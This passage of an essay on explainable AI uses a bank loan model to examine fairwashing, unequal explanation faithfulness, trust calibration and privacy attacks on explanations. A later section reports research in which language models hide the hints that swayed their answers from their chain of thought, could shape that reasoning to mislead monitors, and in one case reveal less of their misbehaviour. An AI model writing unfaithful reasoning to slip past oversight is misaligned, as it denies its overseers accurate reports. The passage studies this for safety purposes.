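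They also tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations. She often could not, even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary choices of settings changed the usual quality scores more than the cherry-picking did. They therefore recommend setting the procedure in advance and making it reproducible, instead of trying to spot dishonest explanations afterwards. The bank, for example, could require the letter to include any counterfactual involving a postcode.

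### When different explanations are a good sign

Popoola and Sheppard point out that a model can produce fair outcomes through unfair reasoning. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in a protected characteristic and both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Outcome statistics would not show this difference. They propose that people with the same relevant features should receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group.

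The bank's model fails this test, which is the right result because the model penalises northern postcodes. The northern applicant who earns £32,000 has a SHAP value of −5 for her postcode, while her southern neighbour with the same income and ratio has 0. But the form letter passes, because it is the same for every applicant. The test is therefore informative about the model only if the explanations are faithful. A bank that fails it should change the model, since making the two explanations match while leaving the penalty in place would be fairwashing.

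Popoola and Sheppard also argue that explanations computed after training cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. That seems right, given how much an explanation can leave out. An inspector can still learn a great deal from a single faithful explanation that shows a penalty, even though she can't conclude much from many that show none.

### An audit that depends on the random seed

Honest explanations also cause difficulties when a suspicious feature is correlated with an innocent one. In many cities, postcodes are correlated with both race and income. Caraker and colleagues consider an auditor who checks whether a model ranks a proxy such as postcode above the innocent feature. They derive from their theorem on feature rankings that if the two features are correlated and similarly important, the audit flags the proxy in about half of all training runs. Two audits of separately trained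 models would then disagree about half the time.

Their condition for "similarly important" is too loose to support this. It allows the average gap in importance between two features to be larger than the gap's standard deviation across training runs. If the average gap equals the standard deviation, their formula implies that the same feature comes out ahead in 84% of runs. The two features are equally likely to come out ahead only when they are equally important on average.

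Even then, chance affects the model only while the bank trains it. If the model the bank deploys relies more on postcodes than on income, that affects applicants, and it would not help them to learn that a different random seed would have made the model rely more on income.

Averaging the attributions of many models would give postcode and income equal weight, which could excuse a deployed model that relies heavily on postcodes. The instability is still useful to a regulator, because if half of the equally accurate models rely less on postcodes, the bank could have picked one of those.

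### Testing outcomes instead

An auditor can compare decisions instead of using attributions, and the ranking theorem doesn't affect such a test. Suppose every past northern applicant earned £30,000 and every southern one £50,000. One model takes off ten points for the lower income, and another takes off ten for the northern postcode. SHAP attributes the deduction to income in the first model and to postcode in the second, but the two models made identical decisions about all these applicants, so any test of past outcomes gives the same result for both.

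If the correlations were weaker, outcomes could also vary between training runs. For example, a northern applicant who earned £50,000 would lose ten points under the postcode model and none under the income model. But the auditor can measure acceptance rates directly for whichever model the bank uses, without deciding how much each correlated feature contributed.

Outcome tests are also limited, because they require someone to choose among the conflicting criteria and don't identify the cause of a difference in outcomes. To find out whether a model uses postcodes, the auditor can change only the postcode on an application and run the model again. This distinguishes the model that uses postcodes from the one that uses income, although both would have refused the same past applicants. Neither test can settle whether low income is an acceptable reason to refuse so many northern applicants, which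 is a legal and moral question.

A company may also change its model after passing an audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair the new model could be if it only has to agree with the old one on the cases the auditor checked. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants from each part of the city and accepts half of each group. After an audit of 200 decisions, it could switch to a model with a gap in acceptance rates of at least 80 percentage points, whichever cases the auditor chose. The calculation assumes the bank can use any model, and auditors can guard against this by sampling real decisions after approval. But *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) lists audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

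### Unequal explanations

Explanations can be worse for one group even when nobody intends it. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often a simple explanatory model reproduced the decisions of the model it explained, and compared the results between groups. For LIME explanations of neural networks, they found:

| What the network predicted | Groups compared | Worst-served group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
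|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 points | 20.6 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

Average faithfulness was above 85% throughout. A high average can hide a large gap between groups because it weights each group by its size. The bank's simplified formula matches 100% of southern decisions but only 70% of northern ones. Its average is still 97% because only a tenth of applicants are northern.

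The worst-served group can also be the majority. In the income data, the worst-served group fell 6.9 points short of the average but 20.6 points short of the other group, so it must have made up about two thirds of the people. The larger group in this dataset is men. A large group pulls the average towards itself, so its shortfall from the average looks small.

SHAP showed no gaps in faithfulness between groups when it used every feature, but this was guaranteed because SHAP values are additively complete and so always reproduce the model's decision. An attribution that put every point on income would also reproduce it. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. Simplifying explanations can therefore reduce their faithfulness more for one group than for another.

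They also prove that if an inspector estimates the gap in acceptance rates from an explanation instead of the model, her error equals the difference between the explanation's average errors on the two groups, with wrongful acceptances counted as positive and wrongful refusals as negative. The direction of the mistakes can therefore matter more to an audit than their number. Suppose the bank accepts 60% of southern applicants and 30% of northern ones. The simplified formula accepts 60% of both, because it wrongly accepts the 30% of northern applicants whom the penalty excludes, so the inspector misses the 30-point gap. If the formula had instead wrongly accepted 15% of northern applicants and wrongly refused another 15%, it would still have matched 70% of the bank's decisions on them, but it would have shown the gap correctly.

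### What narrows the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the gaps. One was to train LIME's simple models twice, giving extra weight the second time to the cases they had got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Training explanatory decision trees on equal numbers from each group mostly did not help, and in one case it made the gap much larger.

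Making the original model fairer had mixed effects on the fairness of its explanations. For the bar exam network, the gap between groups in how often a decision tree reproduced the network's decisions fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the gap in how well the tree ranked people by their chance of a positive prediction rose from 5.8 to 7.0. In the intensive-care data, removing features that carried information about sex cut the gaps in reproduced decisions to 0.6 points or less. A lender would find it difficult to remove such features, because income, job history and postcode all carry information about protected groups.

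Whether such gaps harm anyone depends on how people use the explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer and estimated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. They took the officer's reactions from a study of a different task, so the figure only illustrates a possible harm.

Gaps also appear in explanations of language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared six attribution methods on five models, using four measures of faithfulness, two of simplicity and one of input stability. Of 5,040 comparisons between male and female texts, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least small by the usual convention for effect sizes. The other significant differences were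 negligible.

The differences persisted in models trained only on pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the bias. The differences could also come from the models' task, which was to identify the gender in the sentence, so that the two groups were also the two possible answers. A model could learn to look for feminine words and answer "male" whenever it found none. Faithful explanations of its two answers would then differ, even with balanced data. Dhaini and colleagues also found that different explainers often favoured the same gender for a given model, which fits this account.

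### Letters written by language models

Few applicants can interpret SHAP values, so companies have begun using language models to turn them into letters. This adds another point at which groups can be treated differently. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied 400 people from credit, employment and education data whom a model had classified unfavourably. Five language models wrote a letter to each person based on the three largest SHAP values. The researchers produced versions with the person's group disclosed, withheld or swapped for another to find out what caused any difference.

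Some letters were wrong more often for one group because of a stereotype about a feature. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini, one of the smaller models, described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because of a stereotype that longer experience is better. More women than men had one to five years' experience. As a result, 37% of women and 70% of men received letters that were right about whether the most important feature counted for or against them.

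Withholding the person's group could not fix this, because the mistake came from the feature. Withholding it even made GPT-4o mini less accurate about other facts, such as whether an employee had received outside job offers. More faithful models solved the problem. The two most faithful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups.

But the letters still differed between groups in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6% of the time, but when it knew the race of law school applicants, it told 38% of the non-white applicants and 12% of the white ones that characteristics such as race had played no role. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the 38% to 10%. These statements were true, but they took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned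 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the model knew their race, and 28.0% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about being predicted to fail at school, and this difference disappeared when it didn't know their sex. Withholding race or sex from the model does help with these differences, whereas making the letters more faithful does not.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports much more widespread differences, but the evidence is weak. Five models explained identical decisions about people with different names, and the explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length and tone. The test used the absolute value of each difference, which can never be negative, so almost any variation in wording would make the average significantly greater than zero. Two names from the same group might have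 produced a similar result, and comparing such pairs would have shown how much of the variation was due to group.

### Believing that a decision was fair

A bank could pass every statistical test of fairness and still fail to convince its applicants that it is fair. Psychologists distinguish people's judgements of the outcome, the process behind it, the honesty and thoroughness of the information they received, and the respect with which they were treated. An explanation can improve one of these judgements and harm another. A polite and detailed letter about the postcode penalty may seem honest to the northern applicant but also convince her that the process was unfair.

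In experiments, explanations have both raised and lowered perceived fairness. Deck and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which explanations lowered it when they revealed something that conflicted with people's beliefs about what is fair. The effect also depends on people's self-interest, their political ideology and, as in Kizilcec's experiment, whether they had expected the outcome. A bank that measured success by how fair its letters seemed would therefore have a reason to leave the postcode out of them.

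Lower perceived fairness would be useful if it led people to correct unfair decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this in 2024 by asking people to guess someone's occupation from a short biography, with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Explanations highlighted the words that had influenced each recommendation. When those words were plainly about gender, participants were more likely to override recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, participants tended to accept mistaken recommendations that followed those stereotypes. The explanations changed how much people relied on the system, but did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

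The bank's loan officers could make both kinds of mistake. An officer who sees "postcode −5" for the applicant who earns £32,000 and scored 41 might overrule the model in protest. But removing the ten-point penalty would raise her score only to 51, still below the 60 the bank requires. If the bank replaced the postcode with a financial-looking feature that was just as strongly correlated with living in the north, the same officer might not object. To correct unfair decisions, the officer needs to know what the score would have been without the disputed rule, which an attribution doesn't show.

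### Whether fairness needs faithfulness

Faithful explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair system. A bank whose model penalises some postcodes can remove the penalty without using an explainer, or keep it and explain it faithfully. A regulator who has no evidence except the explanations does need them to be faithful, but only about the rule she is looking for. If she is checking how the model treats postcodes, she doesn't need to know how it treats income. Even faithful explanations are not enough for her if the bank chooses which ones she sees.

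Explanation fairness requires groups to get equally faithful explanations, but those explanations need not be very faithful. The bank could achieve equality by making its letters to southern applicants as misleading as its letters to northern ones. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to maximize faithfulness for the worst-served group. Making every explanation perfectly faithful would close the gap in faithfulness, but some groups could still get letters with less detail or a harsher tone.

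Perceived fairness doesn't depend on faithfulness, since a bank's letter explaining a decision can reassure applicants when it is false and outrage them when it is true. But if the bank wants applicants to have good grounds for believing that it treated them fairly, a faithful explanation can provide them, as can an independent audit of the bank's decisions. Most applicants can more easily check who carried out an audit than whether an explanation is faithful.

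## Plausible explanations and justified trust

A false explanation can reassure a loan applicant as well as a true one can, so a bank that only wants people to trust its model has little reason to make its explanations faithful. Trust is a common reason for wanting explanations, but a more defensible goal is to help people trust systems that deserve it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is an attitude, while *reliance* is behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) also separates measures of attitude from measures of behaviour. Reliance doesn't require trust, since a loan officer who is short of time may accept every decision of a model she distrusts.

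*Trustworthiness* is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call a system trustworthy relative to a "contract" if it can keep that contract. A contract is any explicit expectation, such as accuracy or equal treatment of racial groups. The bank's model might be trustworthy as a predictor of default but not as a neutral judge of northern applicants. A person trusts the system if she believes it will keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. Someone with nothing at stake can't trust a system in this sense, so Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

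Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, consider a system trustworthy to a person if it works properly and she would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector may therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it, although it works equally well for both.

Trust is *calibrated* when its strength matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much accept its errors, and those who trust it too little ignore its good advice. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a loan officer trusts a model because its screens look professional. If the model happens to be as accurate as she thinks, her trust is calibrated but unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse.

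### From a faithful explanation to justified trust

The claim that explanations lead to justified trust depends on four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful.
2. Someone who reads a faithful explanation comes to understand how the model decides.
3. Someone who understands how the model decides can tell when its decisions are likely to be right.
4. People trust a model to the extent that they can tell its decisions are right.

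If all four hold, a reader will trust the model about as much as she should, which may be less than she did before. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust: the reader already trusts the system completely, the explanation reveals a fault, or she can't understand or use it. Only an unusable explanation counts against the argument, because one that reveals a fault ought to lower trust.

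Even in theory, understanding a model may not be enough to know when it is right. A loan officer can memorise her bank's credit-scoring formula and calculate every score by hand without learning whether people who score 60 repay their loans. To find that out, she needs repayment records, or enough experience of lending to recognise a bad reason for a score.

Jacovi and colleagues include this requirement in their account of trust. In their account, a person gains trust from a model's reasoning only if she understands the true reasoning and it matches her prior view of good reasoning. A layperson may be able to follow a small decision tree for a task that requires expert knowledge, but she gains no trust from it because she has no prior view of good reasoning for that task.

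Requiring reasoning to match the reader's expectations means requiring plausibility, so the resulting trust is only as good as those expectations. If an officer believes that people in the north of the city are bad with money, a faithful explanation that includes the postcode penalty will raise her trust in the model. Jacovi and colleagues also describe trust that comes from a model's behaviour, such as a long record of correct predictions. This kind of trust depends much less on the reader's ideas about good reasoning, but the cases in the record have to resemble the ones the model will face.

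They also give an example in which more information makes a poor model useful. Suppose a credit model is right half the time overall, but is right about nearly all salaried applicants and wrong about nearly all self-employed ones. A loan officer who knows this can follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. However, she would need repayment records to find this pattern, because an account of how the model calculates its scores would not reveal it.

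### Trusting as not checking

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. On this view, explanations foster trust in a model only if they justify the belief that it is trustworthy, and if that belief leads the user to check it less.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations usually justify trust. An officer who reads the explanation of every refusal is checking the model, so the more she uses explanations, the less she trusts it in their sense. Tests of accuracy give her a better reason to stop checking, whether or not anyone can explain the model. Explanations may help developers find and repair faults, but tests of the repaired model, rather than the explanations, then justify the trust.

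They find it more plausible that explanations give outsiders reason to trust a model and its user as a pair. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI that classifies skin lesions and is usually more accurate than he is. An explanation shows that the pixels that mattered most lie far from the lesion, so he concludes that the AI has made a mistake and follows his own judgement. The patient has more reason to trust the pair because the dermatologist doesn't fully trust the AI.

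The preference for tests is reasonable when the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model. The classifier in Colin and colleagues' experiment, which told huskies from wolves largely by the background, could pass any test in which the backgrounds were typical. An explanation could warn a user of this before the model had to classify a husky in an unusual place. In reply to a similar objection, Ferrario and Loi argue that an unexplained model with many successes in diverse cases deserves more trust than an explained model with few tests. They are probably right, but a bank that has just started lending in a new region has no such record to consult.

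Whether explanations make the pair more reliable depends on how well the user can pick out the model's errors. Suppose the bank's model gets 10% of its decisions wrong. An officer uses explanations to overrule half of these errors, but she also overrules 6% of the correct decisions. The pair gets 10.4% of decisions wrong, slightly more than the model alone. With a model this accurate, she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one to improve the results. Ferrario and Loi argue for their view philosophically and call for experiments to test it.

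### What people do with explanations

Faithful explanations don't reliably produce understanding, as Baer and colleagues found with highlighting that was completely correct. Technical knowledge doesn't reliably prevent unwarranted trust either. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists placed such trust in models despite understanding some of the mathematics.

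The evidence on whether explanations help people tell right decisions from wrong ones is also discouraging. In 2021 Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment with biographies, explanations did not help people spot the AI's mistakes either.

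A result can look like misplaced trust when the trust is justified. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, describe an experiment by Ayoub and colleagues with a model that checked claims about COVID-19. Explanations raised trust in the model more when the claims were false than when they were true. Atf and Lewis see a risk that people will rely on incorrect information, but someone who trusts the model when it correctly labels a claim as false has not been misled.

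Trust can also come from things that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Atf and Lewis mention a project in Vienna in which residents used a digital platform that calculated their carbon footprints. Details of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the platform mainly because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

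### Trust in a discriminatory model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tried to make people trust a bad model. They first asked 47 law students which information a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most often chose to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

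Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the defendant's record of jail and missed court dates. They wrote the model as if-then rules so that people could read it directly, and produced three explanations of it, also as rules. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

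| What the students saw | Race and gender included? | Jail and missed court dates included? | Agreement with the model's decisions | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with all four | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the desired features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

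Judging by the percentages, each group had only about ten people. The gap between the students who saw race and gender and those who did not is still too large to be due to chance. But the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the desired features helped to mislead anyone.

The misleading explanations matched nearly all the model's decisions but not the reasons for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can match every decision, because a feature that always accompanies another can stand in for it. Suppose every northern applicant to the bank rented a home and every southern applicant owned one. The rule "renting removes ten points if the ratio is above 40%" would then reproduce every score without mentioning postcodes, so matching a model's decisions is not enough to establish that an explanation is faithful.

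The students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, but it did not protect them. Letting people ask their own questions may work better. Six other students used an interactive version that could show how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish the benefit, but the result fits the principle that partial explanations are safer when the reader chooses the question.

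By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, the experiment measured stated willingness rather than trust, because the students had nothing to lose. A judge accountable for the consequences might look more carefully, but she might also have less time than the students, who had no time limit.

### Ninety studies of explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Judging by the precision of their simpler pooled estimate, the studies had about 35,000 participants in total.

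A correlation of 0.196 is weak. If half the participants in an experiment saw explanations, it would mean that a randomly chosen person who saw them had about a 61% chance of trusting the system more than a randomly chosen person who did not. With no relationship, the chance would be 50%.

The narrow confidence interval describes the average correlation across studies, not the one a bank should expect from its own explanations. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. Given the variation Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. Some experiments have found negative effects. Kästner and colleagues cite one by Kizilcec in which too much information eroded trust, and another by Papenmeier and colleagues in which explanations either reduced trust or made no difference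 to it.

The average may also be less meaningful than it looks. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews, observation or similar methods, which are hard to convert into comparable correlations. And a correlation doesn't establish that explanations caused the trust, as the rival causal models of the bank's loan officers showed.

A larger problem is that Atf and Lewis deliberately count two kinds of trust. "Trust empowerment" gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide, while "trust enforcement" presents selected information to create an impression. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations would therefore strengthen the correlation. Atf and Lewis advise designers to focus on trustworthiness. Their average can't show whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems.

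### Why approval is a poor guide to faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is especially dangerous in court, where a judge may believe that a convincing explanation of a risk score reflects how the model produced it.

Better decisions by the user don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights words in a text. When the model is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to reject answers that came with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve. The highlighting would still be false in every case, because neither the words nor the commas had determined the answer. (A real explainer would first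 have to know which answers were right.)

They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. That goes too far, because an inspector can check a single claim without understanding the rest of the model, for instance by changing an applicant's postcode and running the model again. This lets her judge the explanation against the model's behaviour. Asking her whether the explanation sounds right would still measure only plausibility.

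Optimising for approval does no harm when the model's real reasons are the ones people expect. If the bank's reviewers rate letters to southern applicants, they will probably prefer letters about income and debt, which are also the faithful ones. Plausibility and faithfulness conflict when the true reason is surprising or objectionable and the reviewers can't check it. They may well prefer a letter to a northern applicant that leaves out her postcode, since a penalty for living in the north looks like an error or an injustice. If the bank kept the highest-rated letters, the postcode would gradually disappear from all of them. The letters would become more plausible but less faithful in the cases where an applicant or regulator most needs the truth.

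The same danger affects explainers trained on explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on them learns to produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. If loan officers wrote the examples, the generator would learn which reasons officers give, and it could give those reasons even when the model being explained had used others.

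### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can describe its own reasons in fluent text, either after its answer or in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Van den Bulck and colleagues could check their letters against another model's SHAP values, but a language model's explanation of its own answer has no such list of reasons to be checked against.

Researchers get around this by planting a reason in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the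 time. Both models are now old but were among the leading reasoning models of early 2025.

The bank could run a similar test on a language model that assessed loan applications. It could add a note to some files saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the note turned approvals into refusals but the model's written reasons mentioned only income and debt, the bank would know that those reasons left out a decisive factor. Even if the model mentioned the note, the test wouldn't show that its reasons were complete, because the test detects only the influences that the bank planted.

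Later researchers often study a more modest question, *monitorability*, which is whether a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of test. *Intervention* tests plant an influence, as Chen and colleagues did. *Process* tests check whether the text reveals the steps of a solution, such as the theorems that a model used in a proof. *Outcome-property* tests check whether the text reveals something about the result, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked the necessary information.

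Their score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor detects by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of the answers influenced by a hint and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none, and one that guesses by coin toss scores about 0.25.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Reading a model's chain of thought also worked better than watching only its actions, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this advantage as potentially very large.

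These findings don't contradict the low percentages in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because monitorability requires less than faithfulness does. A monitor may notice that a model's calculations supported approval before it abruptly recommended refusal, and infer that something else influenced the decision. The monitor would be right even though the written reasons never mentioned the manager's note. An applicant who read the same text as an explanation would probably just be confused.

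A chain of thought may also be reliable about some things but not others. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates the *process* by which a model reached an answer from the *influences* that explain why it gave that answer. A model that can't do a long affordability calculation without writing it down has to put the steps in its chain of thought. But it can let an applicant's name affect the final decision without mentioning the name. The need to write down the calculation therefore gives some assurance that the chain of thought shows the arithmetic, but hardly any that it would reveal discrimination.

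### How training changes the written reasons

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning is useful but may be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect that ability.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. The first is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, since a model that doesn't need to write down its steps may leave them out. The second is *controllability*, the ability to shape the chain of thought on request, which could also let a model write misleading reasons.

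Different parts of training affect the two abilities. Models that became better at predicting text during initial training also became better at reasoning without writing, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, can increase controllability, as can training on text generated by other models. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

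The evidence on controllability is less settled than that forecast suggests. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that this ability fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. The later study shows that such training can also increase this ability, so the kind of training probably matters as well as the amount.

It is also unclear how closely controllability predicts monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models, using six of Guan and colleagues' tests. The relationship varied with what the researchers asked the models to control and which test they used. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could miss moderate relationships.

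Direct measurements give more reason for concern. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, which reports that Astra's chain of thought contained less information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The result comes from standard monitorability tests, so it doesn't depend on whether either ability is a good proxy.

Some kinds of training are risky because they reward plausible reasoning directly. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing more acceptable reasons. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this pressure as a threat to monitorability, along with accidentally letting the chain of thought influence a model's grades. Even if a developer grades only the answers, habits the model learns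 from writing them may carry over to its reasoning, because the same model writes both. The paper's experiments test another threat, rewards that don't match what the developer wants, and find that these also make models harder to monitor.

Training can also help, but Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers was not enough to make a model's written reasons faithful. With this kind of reinforcement learning, the model at first became more likely to mention the hints it used, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

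### Trust as a target

Kästner and colleagues argue that designers should usually aim for trustworthiness before trust. Designers have more control over trustworthiness, because people's trust also depends on advertising, earlier experiences and what their friends think. A trustworthy system is likely to do less harm, whether or not people trust it. Trust in a bad system tends not to last, since people notice when it fails.

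The last reason is the weakest, because people often can't see the model's failures. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses never gets to repay the loan, so neither she nor the loan officer learns that the model made a mistake. Misplaced trust in the model could last for years, because nothing in the officers' daily experience would correct it. This strengthens the case against making trust itself the target.

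Even a trustworthy model is of little use if the officers ignore it, so the bank has to pay attention to trust as well. It should measure whether that trust responds to the quality of the model. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The bank could do this with old applications whose outcomes it knows, so that no applicant is harmed. If officers accepted 85% of the model's decisions both when it was right 90% of the time and when it was right only 70% of the time, the explanations would not be giving them warranted trust.

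A change in the right direction would not by itself show that their trust was calibrated. Officers who went from accepting 95% of decisions to accepting 90% would have noticed that the model was worse but would still be accepting many of its errors. The bank should measure how often they accept correct decisions and how often they accept wrong ones, and choose explanations that increase the difference.

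On this evidence, designers should aim to make a model trustworthy and let trust follow from that. If a bank's officers ignore a good model, the bank can show them the model's record of predicting repayment and let them test it on cases they know. These are legitimate ways to raise trust because they would lower it if the model were bad.

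## Privacy, trade secrets and the right to an explanation

An explanation that helps an applicant understand a bank's model may also help a rival lender copy the model or a stranger learn about the people whose records the bank holds. The law still requires lenders to explain refusals, so courts and regulators have to decide what each party may learn.

### What an explanation gives away

Suppose a rival sends the bank invented applications from the south of the city. If the bank answers only "yes" or "no", the rival needs about seven applications to find the highest ratio the bank accepts at a given income, to within a percentage point. A counterfactual gives that ratio at once. If the bank replies that 36% would have been low enough with an income of £32,000, and 40% with an income of £40,000, the rival has two points on the border between refusal and acceptance. If the rival also knows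 that the border is a straight line, it can predict the bank's decision on every southern applicant.

This is *model extraction*, which threatens the bank's trade secrets more than anyone's privacy. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that can recover decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a few well-chosen queries can reveal a linear model completely if the counterfactuals are exact. Gradients can disclose even more. In an older experiment by Milli and colleagues, copying an image classifier with 95% accuracy took ten queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels.

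In a second kind of attack, *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Its presence there can itself be sensitive, for instance if a bank trained a debt-collection model only on people who had defaulted. Models often fit their training cases more closely than new ones, so the attributions for training cases may vary less, or their nearest counterfactuals may be further away. An attacker can look for these differences.

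The measured privacy risk varies a great deal. Oksuz and colleagues report in *Explanations Leak* (2026) that adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on brain recordings from 58% to 77%. On home-equity credit data, Pawelczyk and colleagues could identify about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. About 84% of the flags would be right if half the people an attacker checked were in the training data, but only about 36% if one in ten were. In several of their tests on other data, the attack did little better than guessing.

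The refused northern applicant's own letter can also reveal her private information. Suppose she posts the attributions −4, −20 and −5 online but keeps her finances private. Someone who has worked out the bank's formula can infer from the −4 that she earns £32,000, and from the −5 that she lives in the north. Five of the 20 points for the ratio come from the joint penalty, so the other 15 imply that her ratio is 45%. Toma and Kikuchi proved that such exact reconstruction is possible for linear models with exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues demonstrated approximate reconstruction on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The applicant is at risk even though the bank never trained its model on her record.

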